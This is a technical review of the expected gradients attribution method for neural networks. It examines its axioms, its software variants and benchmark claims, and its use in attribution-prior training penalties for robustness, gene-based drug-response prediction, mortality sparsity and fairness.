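When we average over baselines, the first three terms depend only on the means. The last term contains a product of two baseline values, and the average of that product is μ₁μ₂ plus the covariance of x′₁ and x′₂, which measures how far they tend to rise and fall together. Therefore

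EG₁(x) = IG₁(x, μ) − ½ × Cov(x′₁, x′₂)

and the same correction applies to x₂.

With the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0), the covariance is zero because x′₂ is constant, so EG gives the same attributions as IG from the mean baseline (½, 0). With the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1), the covariance is ¼. EG then gives each feature ¼, while IG from the mean baseline (½, ½) gives each ⅜. The difference, EG minus IG, is −⅛, which matches the formula.

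The totals also differ. The EG attributions sum to ½ because the average output of the two baselines is ½. The mean-baseline attributions sum to ¾ because the output at (½, ½) is ¼. Averaging the baselines first ignores the correlation between the two features and compares the input with a point that does not occur in the data.

### Checking the axioms

Erion and colleagues state that EG satisfies the same axioms as IG because it is also a diagonal path method, which means it follows straight lines. But the uniqueness theorems cover only path methods that start from one given baseline, while EG averages over lines with different starting points, so each axiom must be checked separately for EG. The conditions in the last column are derived in this report.

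| Axiom | Claim in the paper | When it holds for EG |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Satisfied | When both networks use the same reference distribution |
| Dummy axiom | Satisfied, under the name "sensitivity" | Always, even for a single draw |
| Linearity | Satisfied | When all the models use the same reference distribution |
| Completeness | Satisfied | Relative to the average output over the references |
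| Symmetry preservation | Satisfied | When the reference distribution treats the two features alike |
| Sensitivity(a) | Not in the list | When the average output over the references differs from the output at the input |

Implementation invariance, the dummy axiom and linearity carry over directly from IG, but linearity requires a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the model. If a user chooses only references with low model scores, two models will usually have different references, and their attributions will no longer add up to those of the combined model.

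**Completeness.** For each baseline, the IG attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging over baselines gives

EG₁(x) + … + EGₙ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

The paper's methods section states completeness in this form. If a patient's predicted risk is 30% and the average prediction in the dataset is 20%, the attributions explain only the extra 10 percentage points, not why the average is 20%.

Erion and colleagues also say that completeness protects EG from saturation, but this is true only relative to the references. For example, the one-ReLU network is flat above x = 1. If the input is x = 2, one reference in ten is 0 and the other nine are 1.5, IG gives 1 from the reference at 0 and nothing from the others, so EG gives 0.1. This correctly measures how much the output differs from its average over the references. But someone who wants to know whether the output would fall if x dropped to 0 might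 wrongly conclude that x hardly matters.

**Symmetry preservation.** The paper's version of this axiom requires equal attributions for symmetric features with identical values. EG violates it in the product example, where swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes the output and both are 1 at the input, but EG gives them ¼ and ¾. The paper argues that EG satisfies the axiom because a symmetric function of symmetric functions is itself symmetric. However, IG from (1, 0) does not treat the features symmetrically, because their baseline values differ. The 2017 axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues applies only when the features also have equal baseline values.

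The corresponding condition for EG is that swapping the two features' values in a baseline doesn't change its probability. Swapping the values also swaps the two attributions, so the features receive equal attributions on average. In the example, if (0, 0) has a probability of ½, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a probability of ¼ each, both features receive ½.

Real data rarely meet this condition, and unequal attributions can be the better explanation. Suppose a lender's model adds an applicant's salary to their rental income, and both are $1,000 a month. If the typical applicant has a salary of $3,000 and no rental income, EG gives the salary a negative attribution and the rent a positive one. The model treats every dollar alike, but the attributions differ because this applicant's salary is lower than is typical and their rental income is higher. A user who wants to know whether the model favours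 one kind of income needs references in which both have the same distribution.

**Sensitivity(a).** This axiom refers to one input and one baseline, so it doesn't apply directly to a distribution. Suppose all the references differ from the input only in feature i. The factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero for every other feature j, so by completeness feature i receives the entire difference between F(x) and the average reference output. That difference can be zero even if F(x) differs from the output at every reference. For example, if F(x) = x and the input is 0, equally likely references −1 and 1 contribute 1 and −1, which cancel.

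### What a zero can mean

IG gives no credit to a pixel that matches its fixed baseline, such as a black pixel when the baseline is black. EG averages over many baselines, and a black pixel differs from the same pixel in most photographs, so EG can give it credit. In examples from ImageNet, Erion and colleagues show EG highlighting some of the black pixels that IG leaves blank. EG also highlights empty regions in images of handwritten digits, which are white on black. The gap at the top of a 4 can matter because filling it in might turn the digit into a 9. However, a few examples do not establish that EG gives these pixels the right amount of credit.

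EG can still give zero to a feature that the model depends on. Suppose a linear model uses blood pressure as an input, and a patient's reading of 120 is the average of two references, 100 and 140. The reading's effects on the score relative to the two references are equal and opposite, so EG averages them to zero. For a linear model, EG gives zero to any feature whose value equals the average of the references, whereas integrated gradients gives zero to a feature whose value equals the baseline.

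This can change for other models. Suppose the risk is ((x − 120)/20)², which rises in both directions from 120. The patient with a reading of 120 has a risk of 0, and both references have a risk of 1. EG attributes −1 to the normal reading, correctly showing that it lowers the risk. IG from the average reading would give 0. This is a good reason to prefer EG to a mean baseline when both high and low values are unusual.

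But for a patient with a reading of 140, the same model and references again give an attribution of zero. The risk is 1 at the input and at both references. On the line from 100 to 140, the risk falls and then rises by the same amount, so the effects cancel. The attribution is zero even though this patient's reading is far from average and is the only feature the model uses. A zero from EG may therefore mean that the model ignores a feature, that the feature has an average value, or that several effects cancel. In the linear example, checking the attributions from individual references would reveal their opposite signs. Here every reference gives zero, so finding the cancellation requires looking at the gradients at separate points or changing the feature and running the model again.

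### GradientSHAP and the Shapley value

Several software libraries offer EG under other names. SHAP, a Python package for attribution, calls it GradientExplainer and describes it as an adaptation of IG that approximates SHAP values, the package's name for Shapley values of predictions. The *Expected Gradients* documentation for the R package innsight gives the EG formula and also calls the method GradSHAP. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) also uses the EG formula to define Gradient SHAP.

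Some implementations add random noise to the input. In Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, GradientShap makes several noisy copies of the input and picks a random baseline for each, along with a random point on the line between the copy and its baseline. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the copy and the baseline, then averages the results. The noise changes the sum of the attributions because each copy has its own output. With F(x) = x², an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the attribution averages 4.25 instead of 4. For a linear model, zero-mean noise doesn't change the average attribution.

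Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* says that the method adds Gaussian noise to each input, but the standard deviation is 0 by default. Captum also takes only five samples by default and, if the user supplies no baselines, uses zero for every feature. With these defaults, the result is a rough estimate of IG from an all-zero baseline, with no averaging over references. On the one-ReLU network with the input 2, the correct attribution is 1, but each sample gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. The average of five samples has a typical error of 0.45 and is exactly 0 in one run out of 32. The example in the *gradient shap* documentation of Interpreto, a library that explains models of text, also uses a single baseline of 0, with noise of 0.1 and 20 samples. Two studies that both report "GradientSHAP" may therefore have computed different quantities.

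The name also suggests a closer link to the Shapley value than EG has. We can compute the Shapley value from each baseline and average the results, as EG does with IG. In the product example, this gives the same ¼ and ¾. But for the function x₁²x₂, with the same input and baselines, EG gives (⅓, ⅔) and the averaged Shapley value is (¼, ¾). More samples will not remove this difference, because the two methods use different rules to divide the effect from the baseline (0, 0).

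According to Captum, the approximation assumes that the features are independent and the explanation model is linear. For a linear model, both methods give each feature its weight times its distance from the average, so they agree exactly. Mei and Lin note that Gradient SHAP does not generally equal the exact Shapley value.

Mei and Lin study bank forecasts of credit losses, where an analyst has to explain why this year's forecast differs from last year's. If the references were many past forecasts, the attributions would add up to the difference from their average instead of the change from last year. They point out that the reference distribution must therefore consist of last year's inputs alone, which reduces EG to IG with randomly sampled positions. They also warn that bank models often sort balances and other continuous inputs into buckets. The output then changes in steps and has zero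 slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based methods miss the effect of these inputs. They recommend keeping random seeds fixed, reporting standard errors and checking that the attributions add up to the change in the forecast, but they report no experiments.

### Adding causal structure

EG counts only a feature's direct effect on the model's output. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends IG and EG to include effects that pass through other features, in order to find the genes that drive a biological process. A transcription factor is a protein that controls the activity of other genes. A network may predict well from those genes while relying little on the gene for the factor itself. Ordinary attributions then give most of the credit to genes downstream of the real cause.

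The method requires a causal graph of which features influence which others. A second model learns to predict each feature from its causes, and the part it cannot predict counts as the feature's own contribution. Suppose the main model is F = x₂, and x₂ equals x₁ plus a remainder. At the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), ordinary IG attributes 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The causal version attributes 1 to x₁, for its effect through x₂, and the remaining 2 to x₂, so the attributions still sum to 3.

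This example violates the dummy axiom, since F ignores x₁. Michiels and colleagues deliberately give up that axiom and say that the method is for describing the data, not for debugging a model. They are right to restrict it, because a bank that used these attributions to check whether its model relied on an applicant's postcode could find a large attribution even if the model never used the postcode. Causal expected gradients (CEG) averages these attributions over baselines, and several other axioms hold only under conditions on the graph and the second model. Symmetry, for example, requires two features to have equal input and baseline values, the same causes and the same effects.

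CEG is also less efficient than EG. In EG, each feature's rate of change along a straight line is xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so one point on the line is enough. CEG has to compare nearby points to estimate how the unexplained remainder changes, which takes several points per baseline.

Michiels and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features, where they could calculate the true causal effect of changing each feature. For features with no causes of their own, the single-baseline version ranked the effects almost perfectly, and IG did considerably worse. With the same number of gradient evaluations, CEG did worse than the single-baseline version, which they attribute to CEG using more baselines but fewer points on each path. In further tests, missing or reversed links in the graph made the single-baseline version worse, while extra links did little harm.

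### The 18 benchmark tests

Erion and colleagues compared EG with IG, plain gradients and a random ranking on 18 tests from a 2020 paper by Lundberg and colleagues. The main dataset has 1,000 examples, 900 for training and 100 for testing. Each example has 60 features, which are random numbers with an average of zero, and some of the features are in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. The label is a linear function of the features.

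Each test ranks the features by attribution and masks them step by step. The tests either keep or remove the top features, which may be those that raise the output, those that lower it, or those that matter in either direction. The masked values are replaced with averages, values resampled from the data or imputed estimates. Combining these options gives 18 tests. In the test called Keep Positive with mean masking, for example, masking starts with the features that supposedly raise the output least. The score is the area under the curve of the output as masking continues, and higher is better on all the tests.

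| Test | EG | IG | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Keep Absolute, imputed | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove Positive, mean | 3.612 | 3.539 | 0.035 | −0.053 |
| Remove Positive, imputed | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Remove Absolute, imputed | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

EG had the highest score on 17 of the 18 tests, and IG narrowly had the highest score on the other, Keep Absolute with imputed values. Erion and colleagues report a one-tailed binomial test with p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin (19/2¹⁸).

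Unlike coin tosses, the 18 tests are not independent. They all use the same dataset, and several measure almost the same thing. Keep Positive masks the features with the least positive effect, so it starts with those that lower the output the most, which Remove Negative also masks first. With mean masking, the random ranking scores 0.033 on Keep Positive and 0.034 on Remove Negative, while EG scores 3.731 and 3.759. If we merge the tests that differ only in how they fill masked values, and then combine pairs like this one, four groups remain. EG leads in all four, but a fair coin lands heads four times in a row with a probability of 1/16, or about 0.06. Other groupings are also reasonable, but this one shows that the published p-value depends on counting related tests as separate evidence.

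The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the advantage. Across the 18 tests, EG scores between 0.1% lower and 7% higher than IG, with a median of 2% higher. A different random dataset or a newly trained network might produce differences this large. Repeating the comparison on many datasets and networks, and counting each dataset as one trial, would check this.

Results on a second dataset, with independent features, give some further support. Erion and colleagues report that EG was best on every test, although its scores on two tests equal IG's to three decimal places. On Keep Positive with mean masking, EG scored 4.096 and IG 4.055. The labels are again linear, so the results add little evidence about complicated networks.

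Given the formula for linear models, we should expect a small gap between EG and IG. The features average zero, so if the network is nearly linear and IG starts from an all-zero input, the two methods should give almost the same attributions. In that case, EG has little chance to differ from IG on this benchmark, and a dataset with strong interactions between features would be more informative.

The gap between EG and plain gradients is much larger, probably because the gradient often has the wrong sign. In a linear model, whether a feature raises or lowers the output depends on both its weight and whether its value is above or below average, but the gradient contains only the weight. Gradients do much better on the tests that ignore sign. A fairer comparison would multiply the gradient by the feature's value minus its average, which for a linear model gives exactly the EG attribution.

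In 2021, Erion and colleagues suggested that averaging over references makes EG robust to different ways of filling in masked features. The scores only partly support this. In the tests that remove features, EG's lead over IG is larger with imputed values than with averages (0.160 versus 0.073 for Remove Positive). In Keep Positive, the lead is smaller with imputed values (0.053 versus 0.064).

Later comparisons of input attributions do not settle whether EG finds important features better than IG does. The tests by Michiels and colleagues concern causal effects, which EG is not designed to measure, and the version with many baselines did worse in them. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the choice of method can change the order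 of features substantially, but disagreement alone does not show which method is right. EG's lead of about 2% on nearly linear data is weak evidence that it finds important features better. At present, the better argument for EG over IG is that it has a different purpose, which is to explain how an input differs from a chosen population.

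## Training a network with expected gradients

If attributions show that a network relies on the wrong features, its owner may want to change the network and not just distrust it. An attribution prior does this during training, by adding a penalty on the attributions to the loss that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Ω(attributions)

The prediction loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Ω is a single number that grows as the attributions depart from what the designer wants, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Erion and colleagues took the word "prior" from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which answers are plausible. Minimising the total loss amounts to finding the most probable network when networks with a low Ω are assumed to be more plausible from the start.

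### The gradient penalty of 2017

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks in this way before the term existed, using gradients as the attributions. One of their motivating cases was a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients, which had learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma because those patients had received better care. A doctor can see that this rule is dangerous, but ordinary training provides no way to use that knowledge.

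In their method, an expert marks the features that should not matter for an example by setting Aᵢ = 1 for those features and 0 for the rest. The penalty for the example is

Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. Ross and colleagues found that logarithms worked best, and the case of two classes suggests why. The slope of log p₁ + log p₂ is the slope of the log-odds multiplied by 1 − 2p₁. At p₁ = 0.99 this factor is −0.98, while the corresponding factor for the probability itself is only 0.01. The flattening in the final softmax step therefore does not hide a feature from the penalty, although flattening inside the network still can.

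They tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a version of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits in which each image has a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square corresponds to the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 55% accuracy on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on plain MNIST. With a penalty on the pixels of the squares, accuracy returned to about the plain MNIST level.

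Another experiment used tiny coloured images that a network could classify perfectly by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. The ordinary network always learned the corner rule. To make it learn the top-row rule, Ross and colleagues had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or in only 50 if every training batch included some of the marked images.

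Choosing the λ that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, the usual method, fails here because the held-out data normally contain the same misleading squares. "Right for the Right Reasons" recommends raising λ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about equal in size. When nobody knows which features to mark, it suggests training once, marking the features with the largest slopes, and training again. One such round was enough to recover the lost accuracy on Decoy MNIST.

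However, a network can avoid a gradient penalty on a feature while still relying on that feature. Suppose x is 1 for patients who smoke and 0 for those who don't, and the output is 0 up to x = ¼, rises steadily to 1 at x = ¾, and stays there. The slope is zero for every patient, so the gradient penalty is zero, even though smoking changes the output from 0 to 1. EG also uses slopes at points between x = 0 and x = 1. If half of the training patients smoke, EG gives smoking an attribution of ½ for each smoker, and a penalty on that attribution can reduce it.

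### One baseline per example

IG would also close the loophole, but it needs too many gradients per example to be practical in most training. Erion and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liu and Avci in which training with IG took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training. EG can use as few as one baseline and one random position on the line per example, which adds one gradient computation to each training step.

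The baselines can come from the same batch, the small set of examples that the network processes in one step. In a batch of four images A, B, C and D, the program shifts the list by one place, so that B is the baseline for A, C for B, D for C and A for D. This avoids reading more data, and each training image serves as a baseline once per epoch (one pass through the training data). With k baselines per example, the program shifts the list k times.

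A single random baseline gives a poor estimate of any one attribution, but it can be enough for training, for the same reason that small batches are. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so errors in different steps tend to cancel. This averaging happens mostly across images. In the 60 epochs of the MNIST experiments, each image was paired with only about 60 baselines, and the network was changing throughout.

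The argument also has a gap, because penalties are rarely linear in the attributions. Suppose that the penalty is the square of an attribution φ, and that a single draw has variance σ². The average penalty with k draws is then

φ² + σ²/k

In the previous section's product example, x₁ had an attribution of ¼ and a variance of 5/48. Its squared attribution is 0.06, but the average penalty with one draw is 0.17 because it includes the variance. More training steps do not remove this excess, so a network trained with k = 1 minimises a somewhat different penalty that also discourages attributions from varying between baselines.

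This extra term can help when the aim is to make the network ignore a feature. The squared penalty on single draws has an average of zero only if almost every draw is zero, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel, whereas they did cancel for the patient with a blood pressure of 140. The extra term is harder to justify for other aims, such as equal attributions for neighbouring pixels. Erion and colleagues state that k = 1 is enough, but they used it only for images. They used 10 baselines for the gene experiment below and 100 for the mortality experiment.

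### Smooth attributions for images

Marking the irrelevant pixels in thousands of photographs is laborious. Erion and colleagues instead wrote penalties that describe a general pattern and need no target for any single feature. For images, they assumed that neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions:

Ω = Σ (|φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|)

Here φᵢ,ⱼ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all pixels and training images. A row with attributions 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. They first divided each image's attributions by their standard deviation so that the network couldn't lower the penalty by shrinking every attribution without changing its predictions.

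They expected smoother attributions to make a network less sensitive to noise. This is plausible, since independent noise moves a score that depends on the average of nine neighbouring pixels only a third as much as one that depends on a single pixel. To test it, they added random noise to the test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared the penalised network to an ordinary one and to one with the same smoothness penalty on its gradients.

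The results depend on how much accuracy on clean images one is willing to lose. The main CIFAR-10 result uses the λ that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. At high noise levels, the network trained with the expected gradients penalty was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, and more accurate than the network trained with the gradient penalty. When accuracy on clean images had to stay within 1%, both penalties gave only modest robustness.

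| Data | Limit on lost accuracy | Ordinary network | With the EG penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.9925 | 0.9836 |
| ImageNet, 1 epoch of further training | None stated | 0.709 | 0.699 |
| ImageNet, 1.25 epochs | None stated | 0.709 | 0.674 |

On MNIST, penalising gradients worked about as well as penalising EG. So EG has a clear advantage over gradients only in the setting that lowers accuracy on clean photographs by eight percentage points. Few users would accept that loss unless they expected very noisy images, and those users could also train the network on noisy images. The comparison doesn't include that alternative.

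### Similar attributions for related genes

The second penalty uses knowledge about which genes work together. The task was to predict how well a drug kills the cancer cells of a patient with acute myeloid leukaemia, given the activity of the patient's genes and the identity of the drug. The data contained 30,816 samples covering 218 patients and 145 drugs. Erion and colleagues kept all of a patient's samples in the same part of the data, so the test measured predictions for new patients.

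A public database gives a weight Wᵢⱼ to each pair of genes, which is larger for pairs that are more likely to interact. The penalty is

Ω = Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

where φ̄ᵢ is the average size of gene i's attribution over all samples, ignoring its sign. Two strongly linked genes with very different attributions therefore add a large amount to the loss. They trained an ordinary network first and then gave it five more epochs, alternating between the ordinary loss and the penalty.

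They trained each kind of network ten times and compared the share of variation in drug response that it explained in the test patients. The penalised networks did better than ordinary ones (t = 3.59, p = 0.002) and better than graph convolutional networks, which build the gene links into their layers (t = 3.30, p = 0.004). Three controls gave no significant gain over an ordinary network:

- the same penalty with the gene links placed at random (t = 1.25, p = 0.23)
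- the same penalty on gradients instead of EG
- five more epochs without any penalty (p = 0.76)

The controls make it likely that the biological links helped, and not just the extra training or smoothing. The evidence would be stronger with a direct comparison of the real and random graphs, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The ten repetitions also used the same split of patients, with about 44 in the test set, so they show that the gain holds across random starts but give little evidence of how it would vary with other patients.

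Erion and colleagues also checked which biological pathways the most important genes belonged to. They found about 155 significant pathways for the penalised network, several of them relevant to leukaemia, and only two for the ordinary network. This difference is less impressive than it looks, as they partly acknowledge. An ordinary network can pick one gene from each group of related genes, but the penalty spreads the credit over the whole group. The penalised network's top genes will therefore almost automatically share pathways.

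### A few important features for predicting mortality

The third penalty favours networks that rely on few features. The usual approach is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. However, it charges more for one feature with a weight of 1 than for ten features with weights of 0.05, although the first model is sparser. Erion and colleagues instead used the Gini coefficient G, which economists use to measure inequality of income, and applied it to the average attribution sizes φ̄ᵢ:

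Ω = −2G = −Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (n Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ)

With four features, G is 0 for average attribution sizes of (1, 1, 1, 1), 0.5 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0.75 for (1, 0, 0, 0). Doubling every attribution leaves G unchanged, since G depends only on their relative sizes.

They tested this penalty on an American health survey of 13,000 people, with 118 features such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The network predicted who would be alive ten years later. To imitate a study with little data, they trained it on only 100 people, used another 100 to choose λ, and tested it on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the network ranks a random survivor above a random person who died.

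The Gini penalty on EG gave a higher average AUC than every earlier method tested. The table shows some of these comparisons. The last column is t divided by √200, which equals the average advantage divided by the standard deviation, across runs, of the difference between the two methods.

| Alternative to the Gini penalty on EG | t | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on all weights | 4.3 | 0.3 |
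| L1 penalty on EG | 11.5 | 0.8 |
| Gini penalty on gradients | 15.1 | 1.1 |
| L1 penalty on gradients | 18.3 | 1.3 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 1.6 |

Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that EG is a better basis for a penalty than gradients. Both the Gini penalty and the L1 penalty worked better on EG than on gradients, so the improvement does not come only from the new formula. The Gini penalty on EG has a much smaller lead over an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, an advantage of 0.3 standard deviations means that it did better in only about 62% of runs. All 200 runs used data from one survey, so the tiny p-values do not show that the result would hold for other data.

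### The dispute with CDEP over speed

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) proposed an alternative to EG called contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). For a given group of features, contextual decomposition splits the output of each layer into a part that comes from the group and a remainder. The group's part at the last layer is its importance, β. CDEP penalises the absolute difference between β and a target, such as zero for a region that should not matter.

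"Interpretations Are Useful: Penalizing Explanations to Align Neural Networks with Prior Knowledge" argues that penalties on gradients are slow because training must compute the gradient of a gradient, which also more than doubles the memory required. CDEP computes importance in the forward pass, so it needs only ordinary backpropagation. Many users also freeze the early layers of an existing network and train only the last few. CDEP then needs no gradients in the frozen layers, whereas EG needs them all the way back to the input. The paper describes CDEP as often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based methods.

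Their main example was a set of 21,654 images of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions and none of the cancers appear beside a coloured patch. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for an ordinary network, 0.89 for CDEP and 0.75 for the gradient penalty of 2017. They left EG out of this comparison, citing "prohibitively slow training and large memory requirements".

Erion and colleagues reran the speed comparison with CDEP's public code and found the opposite result: EG was faster than CDEP and used less memory when they trained all the layers. EG's requirements were almost the same as the gradient penalty's. They attributed CDEP's speed to the frozen layers, whose results it can compute once and store. They also suspected that the CDEP team had used far more than one baseline per example.

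Both teams are right about the setting they chose. Rieger and colleagues present frozen layers as an advantage of their method, and they report that without freezing, CDEP's computing requirements on Decoy MNIST were similar to those of the other methods. Their broader claim about speed therefore does not hold for networks trained in full. Erion and colleagues expect CDEP to be more efficient when a user cares about a few groups of features, tunes only part of the network, and has an architecture that contextual decomposition supports. CDEP would be impractical for their smoothness penalty because it needs another forward pass for every feature, which means 3,072 passes for one three-colour CIFAR-10 photograph.

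Accuracy depends on the task as well. These are the CDEP team's own results on two versions of MNIST:

| Test accuracy | No penalty | CDEP | Gradient penalty | EG penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Colour MNIST | 0.2% | 31.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |

In Colour MNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted in the test. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, and EG reached that level only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer for every image. This is probably because the misleading colour and the useful shape are in the same pixels, so no set of pixels should have zero attribution. CDEP can penalise the contributions of individual pixels without penalising those of groups. Its 31% accuracy is still poor, since an ordinary network classifies plain digits almost perfectly.

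### Exact attributions in a single pass

The remaining cost of EG comes from its sampling. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, avoid it by changing the network. Their method requires that multiplying the input by any α ≥ 0 multiplies the score by the same number:

F(αx) = αF(x)

Taking the slope of both sides in feature i shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x for every α above zero. The gradient is therefore constant along the straight line from an all-zero baseline to the input, and IG needs only one gradient:

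IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

This is gradient times input, which is exact for such networks. The function min(x₁, x₂) meets the condition. Its slopes at the input (1, 3) are 1 and 0, so the attributions are (1, 0), as in the earlier comparison with the Shapley value. The one-ReLU network that illustrated saturation does not meet the condition because its formula contains constants.

A network meets the condition if it has no bias terms and every other step respects scaling, as ReLU, average pooling and max pooling do. Softmax does not, so the method explains the raw scores before it. To test the effect of removing the biases, Hesse and colleagues trained three classifiers on ImageNet with and without them. They measured how often the right label was among the network's top five predictions and how far gradient times input was from IG.

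| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference from IG with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

They also repeated the mortality experiment with the Gini penalty. Their method gave a higher AUC than EG with one baseline. EG needed about 32 baselines to match it and did slightly better with more. This independently confirms that better attributions make the penalty more effective, and shows that k = 1 is not always enough. All 100 training examples fit in one batch here, so each epoch is a single step and errors have few steps over which to cancel.

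With 32 baselines on ResNet-50, one training step took 1.12 seconds with EG, about 130 times as long as the 0.0086 seconds with the one-pass method. EG also used 3.5 times as much memory. But the number 32 comes from a small network for survey data, and the timing used batches of only two images. Erion and colleagues trained their image networks with a single baseline, which would make the difference far smaller.

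The one-pass method also requires the network to output zero for an all-zero input. It uses a fixed baseline, which EG was meant to replace, so features that match the baseline get zero attribution. This matters less in the mortality data, where an all-zero input represents an average person.

In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to any baseline. They study graph neural networks, which make predictions about things such as molecules from their parts and the links between them. They replace each ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a learned number, so that the score is a polynomial in the input features. With L such layers, the slope along the straight line is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule, gives its integral exactly from 2ᴸ⁻¹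 points. Three layers need four points, but ten would need 512, so the method suits shallow networks. Feng and colleagues use it to explain trained networks, but it would also make an exact IG penalty practical during training.

### Whether the network changes or only its scores

A penalised network will usually do well on the measure that its training minimised, so a different test is needed to find out whether it now relies on different features. The most direct test is to alter the suspect feature and check the predictions, as Decoy MNIST does by making the squares random.

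By that test, penalties can change what a network relies on. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports results on Decoy MNIST and a second decoy dataset. On the second, an ordinary network was 58.3% accurate, one trained with CDEP was 76.7% accurate, and one trained with the gradient penalty was 89.4% accurate. A network that had never seen a decoy reached 89.1%, so the gradient penalty removed practically all of the harm despite its loophole, while CDEP removed only part of it.

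The same comparison on skin lesions was less encouraging, as neither penalty helped. On images without patches, accuracy was 88.4% with no penalty, 88.1% with the gradient penalty and 87.9% with CDEP. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy only slightly here, whereas Rieger and colleagues had found a large drop in AUC, though they note that limited memory kept them from trying many settings for it. Their own method, CDEP, beat the simpler remedy of discarding the training images with patches by only 0.01 in AUC.

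EG penalties need such tests too. EG uses points on straight lines between training examples, where all the features change together. Swapping the square in one corner while keeping the digit gives an image that is probably not on any of these lines, so low attributions during training do not guarantee that the swap has no effect. The 97.8% on Decoy MNIST is good evidence that the EG penalty worked there.

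In the other EG experiments, the evidence that training changed the network and not just its attributions is indirect. The gene and mortality networks made better predictions for new patients, which they could not have done if only their attributions had changed. On ImageNet, the smoothness penalty on EG also made maps from IG and plain gradients smoother, which Erion and colleagues take as a sign that the network itself had changed. That seems right, though all three methods use the same gradients. For the mortality networks, Erion and colleagues measured sparsity by the Gini coefficient of the attributions, which the penalty is designed to increase. Retraining on the few features with large attributions would show whether the others were unnecessary.

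Even a real change to the network may not achieve the designer's purpose, because other features can carry the same information. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, an ordinary network wrongly flagged 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Training without race changed these rates only to 44% and 23%, since other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. When they used CDEP to increase the importance of race, the rates fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy. A penalty that drove the attribution for race to zero could at best have made the network behave like the one trained without race.

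### Similar explanations for different groups

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, train on attributions to make models fairer. Common fairness methods compare error rates between groups, such as men and women. Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model with equal error rates can still reach its decisions differently for each group, so they also penalise differences in explanation.

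For each person, the method computes integrated gradients (IG) twice, using a different baseline each time. The first baseline is the average of the people in the first group who have the same true outcome as that person, and the second is the corresponding average for the second group. The method scales both attribution vectors to the same length and adds the distance between them to the loss, along with a penalty on unequal error rates. Each attribution uses 8 or 16 points on the line between the baseline and the input, so training takes roughly that many times as long as usual.

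They tested the method on four public datasets about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing. The distance between explanations fell by about two thirds or more on each, for example from 0.190 to 0.066 on German credit data. Predictive performance stayed close to that of an ordinary network. However, they penalised this distance during training, so its fall is not independent evidence that the networks treat people more alike. The gap in error rates fell clearly on the credit data, from 0.333 to 0.120, but hardly at all on the income data, from 0.142 to 0.141.

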